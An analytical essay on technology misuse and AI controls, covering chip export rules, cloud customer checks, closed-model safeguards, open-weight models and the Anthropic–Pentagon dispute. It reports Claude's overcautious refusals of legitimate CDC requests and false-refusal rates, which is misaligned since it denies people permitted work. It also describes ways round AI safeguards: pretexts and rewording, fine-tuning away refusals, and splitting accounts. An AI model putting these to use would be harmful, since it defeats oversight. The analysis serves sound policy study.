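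These models are simplified and do not give the level of spending at which the advantage changes sides. Garfinkel and Dafoe also leave attacks with pathogens and various forms of terrorism to future work. The balance between attack and defence depends on the attacker's aim, too. In Ukraine, a drone usually beats a soldier in the open, which favours the attacker, but drones also make territory harder to capture by stopping armoured vehicles from reaching the front.

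A larger advantage for the attacker does not always mean more harm. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states and finds that an intermediate advantage is worst. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be short and small. When neither attack nor defense has a large advantage, states pay for big armies to deter each other, and any war is large.

### Who wants to use it?

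The four accounts deal more with means than with motive. In most of the earlier cases, the motive came from a shortage, such as Ukraine's lack of artillery shells. Small drones were available because they were cheap and simple, but the shell shortage better explains why Ukraine's army began using them in large numbers when it did.

Many attackers also have easier options. In July 2016 a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Someone with that aim gains little by spending years on a more exotic weapon. Substitutes also make controls less effective. Suppose a ban on one chemical prevents 100 bombings that would have killed two people each, but 60 of the bombers use knives instead and kill one person each. The ban then saves 140 lives instead of 200.

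Norms can restrain people who have a weapon and a reason to use it, but it is hard to separate the effect of norms from that of fear. In the Second World War, the main armies in Europe had large stocks of poison gas but did not use it against each other, although Germany murdered people with gas in its camps on an enormous scale. The armies may have thought gas disgraceful, feared retaliation, or expected little from it against soldiers with masks. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, against an enemy that had little protection and could not reply in kind, which suggests the norm was weak without the threat of retaliation.

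A norm also works better if violations are easy to see. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession, and Vaynman and Volpe note that battlefield use was easiest for others to observe. They suggest that states could similarly agree on behaviour for technologies in the dead zone, instead of trying to limit what others own. Under such an agreement, however, governments can respond only after the damage is done.

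The risk of being caught discourages some people from trying, and police can stop others while they are still collecting materials, as happened to the bomb-maker in Birmingham. The risk has little effect on email fraud, because swindlers can work from another country and few face prosecution. A suicide bomber does not fear punishment afterwards, so detection helps only if it comes before the attack.

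### Drones, germs and nuclear weapons

The factors combine very differently in three technologies that governments and the public have feared.

| Factor | Small drones | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Many armies and armed groups need cheap firepower | Few, because germs are slow, hard to aim and may infect the attacker's own side | Some states that fear a stronger enemy, and a few terrorist groups |
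| Access | Shops and online sellers | Much published knowledge and ordinary laboratory equipment, but dangerous strains are harder to get | Very few, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium |
| Ability to use | Short training for a pilot | Rare, because much of the skill comes from practice | Mostly states with a large technical workforce |
| Damage per use after defences | Usually one vehicle or a few people | Small in most known attacks, but potentially enormous | Enormous, with hardly any defence |
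| Record | Up to hundreds of thousands of hits a month in Ukraine | Few confirmed attacks since 1945 | Nine states have them, and one has used them, twice |

Drones meet nearly all of Cronin's criteria, and they have spread much as she would expect. But her account is about armed groups, and the heaviest users have been two states. Horowitz's account explains more about the states' use, because making and using millions of drones a year takes money, factories and new kinds of military unit. Vaynman and Volpe correctly predict that no treaty limits drones. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models are the least helpful. Both armies have spent heavily on attack and defence for years without defenders gaining a lasting advantage, and the models cannot show whether further spending would soon give them one or never would.

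Access alone is a poor guide to how far a technology is exploited, as the history of biological weapons shows. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill large numbers of people. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo, but the strain was a harmless one that vets use as a vaccine, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. The sect turned to nerve gas and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. In 1984 members of another religious group gave 751 people in Oregon food poisoning by contaminating salad bars, but nobody died.

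The deadliest recent biological attack probably came from an expert. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist who had worked on anthrax for the US Army for many years. He killed himself before any trial, and some scientists still doubt the finding. If the FBI was right, the greatest risk came from the few people who already had the skill, many of whom worked in government laboratories.

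States with far greater resources have also held back. The Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people to work on biological weapons after it joined the 1972 convention banning them, but it is not known to have used them in war. Horowitz's theory can explain how it acquired the weapons but not why it left them unused. It already had nuclear weapons, which were faster and easier to aim. The secret programme supports Vaynman and Volpe's view that such a ban is very hard to verify. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the government blamed bad meat and kept up that story for over a decade. Biological weapons have not been widely used despite the lack of verification, so a treaty's weakness is a poor measure of how much harm a technology will do.

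For nuclear weapons, the tightest limit is access to enriched uranium or plutonium. A civilian enrichment plant can make material for a bomb, so military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states still accepted intrusive inspections because inspecting nuclear plants reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they meant nuclear secrets.

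Money and organisation do not explain which states have nuclear weapons. Pakistan and North Korea built them, while Japan and Germany, which are much richer and have the engineers, rely on American protection instead. South Africa built six and dismantled them. The offence-defence balance is also misleading on its own. Almost nothing can stop a nuclear attack once it is under way, but states have had good reason not to launch one because the victim may be able to retaliate.

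### How much can history show?

These accounts all rely on a few cases. Cronin's main historical examples are two weapons, Horowitz tests his theory on four innovations, and Garfinkel and Dafoe use historical events mainly to illustrate their models. Three contrasting technologies are too few to test six or more factors, because several combinations of factors would explain them equally well. Drones are cheap, simple and hard to regulate, and they met an urgent need, so one cannot tell from their spread which of these factors mattered most.

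Choosing cases after the harm has happened also makes the warning signs look more reliable than they are. Suppose there are 1,000 civilian technologies, and 200 of them are cheap, simple and easy to carry. Attackers adopt 10 of those 200 and 2 of the other 800. A historian who studies only the 12 that became weapons will find that 10 of them, or 83%, had the three traits, but will miss that 95% of the technologies with those traits never became weapons. The traits make misuse 20 times as likely in this example, but they are still a poor basis for predicting that a particular technology will be misused.

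Prevented misuse mostly leaves no trace. Police may keep a foiled plot secret to protect an informant, and nobody records the people who considered an attack and gave up because it looked too difficult or risky. A control that works well can therefore look unnecessary. Secret programmes distort the record in the opposite direction, by hiding misuse that did happen. A count of biological weapons programmes based on official statements in 1985 would have missed the Soviet one, the largest in the world.

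Rare disasters are the hardest to judge from experience. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. If the yearly chance of use had been 5% throughout, the chance of such a long gap would be under 2%, so a risk that high is unlikely. With a yearly chance of 1%, the chance of the same gap would be about 44%, and with 0.1% it would be about 92%. The record is therefore consistent with both of these lower risks, although one is ten times the other.

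## How easily can AI chips and models be turned to harm, and which controls work?

People who want to use AI for harm can get it in five ways: buying advanced chips, renting chips from a cloud provider, using a closed model (one whose developer does not publish its parameters), downloading an open-weight model, or running a small model on a cheap device such as a drone's guidance module. The factors that explain why drones spread further than germ weapons vary a lot among these five routes.

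| | Access | Skill | Cost | Telling harmful use from ordinary use | Defence against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Through sellers and, for some countries, export licences | High, because the owner must build and run a cluster | Tens of thousands of dollars a chip | Hard, because the chip is the same | The seller can rarely switch off a chip it has sold |
| Rented compute | An account with a provider | Fairly high, but the provider runs the building | About $2 to $5 an hour per chip | Hard, because the provider seldom sees what the chips compute | The provider can close the account |
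| Closed model | An account with the developer | Low | Often free or a small monthly fee | Easier, if the developer can read the requests | The developer can refuse a request or close the account |
| Open-weight model | A download | Moderate | Free, apart from the hardware | Almost impossible from outside | Only at the target |
| Small model on a cheap device | Ordinary shops | Moderate for the maker, low for the user | Often a few hundred dollars or less | Almost impossible before an attack | Only at the target |

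Companies that sell chips, rent out compute or run closed models can turn customers away. A chip seller can do this only at the sale, but a cloud provider can close an account at any time, and the developer of a closed model can refuse individual requests. A developer who has published a model's parameters can't take them back, and a shop that sells small computers to hobbyists has little reason to ask what they are for. Most of the defence against open-weight and small models therefore has to happen at the target, with software patches, nets and interceptors.

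### Chips and export licences

The US Commerce Department enforces the main export controls on AI chips, which require companies to get a licence to ship chips above certain performance limits to China. The October 2022 limits covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia then designed the H800, which calculates as fast as the H100 but has slower links. In October 2023 the department dropped the condition about links, which put the H800 over the limit, and Nvidia designed the slower H20 to stay under it.

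The limit on the H20's speed held back training more than inference, which is what an army needs to read files or translate intercepted messages. The H20's rated speed is about 15% of the H800's, but in the LMSYS tests of DeepSeek's models, a server with H20s processed input at about 32% of the speed of one with H100s and generated output at about 26%. The two tests were not identical, but the H20 probably did better than its rating suggests because running a language model depends heavily on how fast a chip can fetch data, and the H20's memory is slightly faster than the H100's.

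American policy has changed several times. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well, and Nvidia warned of a loss of up to $5.5 billion, but the government reversed that decision in the summer. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications to sell China the H200, which it had previously presumed it would refuse. By the department's own measure, the H200 is more than six times as fast as the H20. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips, the buyer has to check who uses them, and shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of those to American customers. The government also collects 25% of the chips' value.

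The Trump administration controls chip exports to the Gulf through individual licences. In May 2025 it abandoned a Biden-era plan that would have capped chip exports by country. In November 2025 it allowed G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

Smugglers avoid the controls by buying servers through shell companies in countries with fewer restrictions and then sending them on. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China this way in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That middle estimate would be about 5% of ChinaTalk's rough figure for all the compute in China, and far more than the military tasks described earlier would need, apart from frontier training.

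Seizures are small compared with estimated smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,300 chips, or 4% of the middle estimate for a single year. The January rule could matter more than smuggling. If Nvidia sold a million H200s in the United States, the rule would let it sell up to 500,000 in China, more than three times that estimate. Actual sales would depend on whether the Commerce Department approved the licences and Chinese buyers wanted the chips.

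Timing a chip's replies could help to show where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded request and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away. If a chip that is supposed to be in Singapore is actually in southern China, about 2,000 km away, its reply would take at least 13 milliseconds to reach a server in Singapore. Nvidia built software for locating chips in 2025, but made it optional for customers. A smuggler could disconnect the chips from the internet, so the check works only if a missing reply is also treated as a warning.

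### Checks on cloud customers

Export controls apply when a chip moves to another country, so a Chinese company may be able to legally rent chips located outside China. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that China's Tencent was using Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Japan through a Japanese provider. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to bring such remote access under export controls.

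Cloud providers carry out most checks on their customers. They can ask for identity documents, look up the owners of a company and compare names with sanctions lists. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would require American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models. A provider can also see how many chips a customer uses, for how long and how much data moves between them, which makes a large training run fairly easy to spot. Military use is harder to spot, because software that translates intercepted phone calls looks much like software that translates films.

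*In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), a law-firm paper, suggests that companies label military workloads or route them through separate equipment, but says this is often not feasible. When a government buys an ordinary commercial service, only the end user may be able to tell military work from civilian work. Labels also depend on the customer's honesty.

Attackers can get around a provider's customer checks by using false names, stolen accounts or resellers, or by splitting the work across accounts. If a provider looks closely only at customers with more than 1,000 chips, ten accounts with 500 each will escape notice. Splitting the work this way is possible for inference, but not for training a large model on closely linked chips.

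There is little data on how many bad customers these checks catch. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might make in a few weeks. If Anthropic's numbers are right, it found the accounts only after the companies had collected most of what they wanted.

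### Safeguards inside closed models

A developer can also build limits into the model and the service around it. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes three layers of limits on the commercial version of Claude. Training teaches the model to refuse some requests. Separate software monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. A usage policy lists what customers agree not to do.

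Users get past refusals by rewording a request, hiding its purpose or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. The group that used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations in 2025 told the model that it worked for a security company testing its clients' defences, and the model had no way to check this.

Anthropic published a measurement of the second layer in early 2025. Without the extra software, 86% of 10,000 machine-written attempts to trick a model succeeded, and with it 4.4% did. The software raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. An attacker who could make 50 independent attempts at a 4.4% success rate would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts are seldom independent, though, and the developer of a closed model can block an account after the first few, which is not possible with a published model.

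That advantage shrinks when the model runs on the customer's machines. Claude Gov, the version for American security agencies, records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot intervene. The court found that the usage policy for the Pentagon was purely a matter of contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

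### Open weights and the gap

A licence offers even less protection against misuse of an open-weight model. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its Llama models, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on Llama 2. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not withdraw the model. Days later, Meta changed its policy to let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

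Users can remove a published model's refusals by training it a little more. In 2023 researchers did this to the largest Llama 2 chat model with a single GPU and less than $200, after which it refused only about 1% of harmful requests. A more durable safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In a 2025 experiment called Deep Ignorance, researchers filtered out texts useful for making biological weapons, and the model resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on such texts. Filtering does not help if the user supplies the missing information with the question, and it is poorly suited to preventing cyberattacks because writing ordinary software requires the same knowledge.

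The remaining option is not to publish the strongest models. Developers now mostly make this choice themselves, and one company's restraint has little effect if another publishes an equally good model. A government can bind companies in its own territory, but an American ban would not reach China, where many of the best open-weight models are made.

How long a restriction on a closed model stays effective therefore depends on how far behind open-weight models are. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that they were about three months behind on average. A year earlier it had estimated about a year, but with different methods, so some of the apparent change may not be real. It also estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card match the best models about nine months later.

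On those figures, if a closed model gained a dangerous skill in January and refused to help attackers with it, someone with a few servers could run an open-weight model with the same skill by April, and someone with a gaming computer could do so by October. The real delay could be longer, because the estimates rely on test scores, which developers can train for, and an open-weight model with the same score may be worse at a long, unfamiliar task. The delay could also change quickly, since only a few companies publish the strongest open-weight models and any of them might stop.

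Delaying attackers' access to a capable model helps if defenders use the time to fix their software. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find and repair weaknesses in important software, and later extended the programme to about 150 more in over fifteen countries. If attackers can run a comparable model three months later, these organisations have about that long to make repairs. Even after attackers get such a model, computing power limits how many agents they can run. Anyone can copy an open-weight model for free, but running 100,000 agents on it still takes about 500 servers.

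### Anthropic and the Department of War

The clearest test of usage terms in 2026 concerned two prohibitions in the Pentagon's contract for Claude, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on lethal autonomous warfare. The contract already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include such a clause.

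Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, though he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind AI. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

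The Pentagon mainly argued that the law and elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto. A memorandum by Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. Michael later said that in a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

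Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. When the deadline came, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told every company that worked with the military to end all business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

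The government made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August the court in California ruled for Anthropic. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no fair chance to respond. The court also held that one of the laws, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", did not apply, but stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

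On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and the majority held that it does not require bad intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear deaths if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the second law, like the first, required malicious intent. The majority also attributed the designation to the failed contract talks and saw no link to Anthropic's public statements, the opposite of what the California court found.

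The courts also looked differently at Anthropic's power over Claude. In California, nobody disputed that the company cannot change or shut down a model after delivery, or that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The appeals court thought training could itself limit military operations, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Both points are sound, because a developer that can't control a model after delivery still decides in training what it will refuse, and tests can miss a rare refusal. If a model wrongly refused one request in 10,000, a test with 1,000 requests would have about a 90% chance of missing the problem. Any supplier's model carries this risk, which makes it a weaker reason to single out Anthropic.

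As a result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but Hegseth's wider ban on business with Anthropic is not in force. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to accept this one because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Relations have warmed in the meantime. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, citing the BBC, reports that Trump met Amodei twice in the week before the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude.

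### Can a company hold a limit against a state?

Microsoft's restriction of an Israeli military unit in 2025 went more smoothly. After the Guardian's August report on Unit 8200's surveillance data, Microsoft brought in outside lawyers, and on 25 September it disabled the unit's use of certain storage and AI services. It said it had not looked at the customer's data and had relied on its own business records. Its review in May had missed the problem, so Microsoft learned of it from journalists.

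Microsoft could enforce its terms because the data was on its own machines. But the Guardian reported that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and that the newspaper's sources expected the data to go to Amazon's cloud. If so, the unit lost some time and money because of the restriction, but the surveillance did not end. Microsoft was also dealing with a foreign ministry, which had much less power over the company than the Pentagon had over Anthropic. Microsoft kept its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

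Anthropic risked greater losses by holding its position. It told the Washington court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April that court refused to suspend the designation because it gave more weight to the government's control of wartime procurement than to financial harm to one company. Anthropic kept its two limits in the contract for as long as the Pentagon used Claude. But the company could not see how the Pentagon used the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon followed those limits.

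In both cases the company could refuse to take part, but could not stop the state from looking elsewhere. If a state has four possible suppliers, and each has an independent 50% chance of refusing a particular use, the chance that all four refuse is about 6%. A state that can run a good enough open-weight model on its own machines needs nobody's permission. The Pentagon could use other suppliers or open-weight models when it replaced Claude. A limit is more likely to hold if every supplier adopts it or a legislature makes it law. A law would also answer the Pentagon's objection that a private company should not set the rules.

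The D.C. Circuit's ruling may make AI companies less willing to restrict how their models are used. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the government may now be able to act against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Seventeen former security officials who served under both parties told the court that the decision would discourage developers from setting safeguards at all, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government says the case raises no broad legal question. If the decision stands, a supplier that wants limits will probably find it safer to negotiate them privately before signing a contract than to defend them in public.

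Hickey and colleagues advise companies to publish the "red lines" they will not cross for government customers, so that an enemy is less likely to treat their staff as taking part in the fighting. Amazon's terms of service probably would not have influenced Iran's decision to launch its drones, but a public statement of limits could still matter to a court.

### What the controls cost other people

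Controls also stop people who mean no harm. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff have good reasons to ask about dangerous germs. Anthropic fixed the problem by adapting the model's use to the agency's work, and the California court saw no sign that anyone had been malicious or careless. A small laboratory without direct contact with the developer might have waited longer for a fix. The overcautious safeguard also weakened Anthropic's legal case, because the appeals court later counted the refusals as evidence that Claude could be unreliable in war.

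At a false refusal rate of 0.38%, a service with 10 million harmless requests a day would wrongly refuse another 38,000 of them. Most of those users can rephrase, but a hospital's security team responding to an attack may not have time. The filter also takes more computing power. An operator that needed 1,000 servers without it would need about 237 more, at a time when chips are scarce.

Cloud checks reduce customers' privacy, since a provider that inspects workloads can also read a hospital's records. Limits on open weights would hurt universities, defenders, and companies that must keep data in their own country and so cannot send it to an American service. The Pentagon turned to open-weight models after its dispute with Anthropic because no supplier could withdraw them. A small country that fears losing its data centres or its foreign providers can keep a model on its own disks as a backup.

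Chip controls cost Nvidia sales and give Chinese buyers a reason to choose Chinese chips, which could in time weaken the controls. They also shut out ordinary Chinese companies and researchers, who far outnumber the military users. Controls are easier to justify for large orders than for small ones. Few hospitals or universities need 10,000 accelerators in one place, so checking such orders closely would burden few people and make it harder to hide frontier training and very large fleets of agents. Checking every purchase of sixteen chips would burden thousands of harmless buyers, and a determined army would probably still find a seller.
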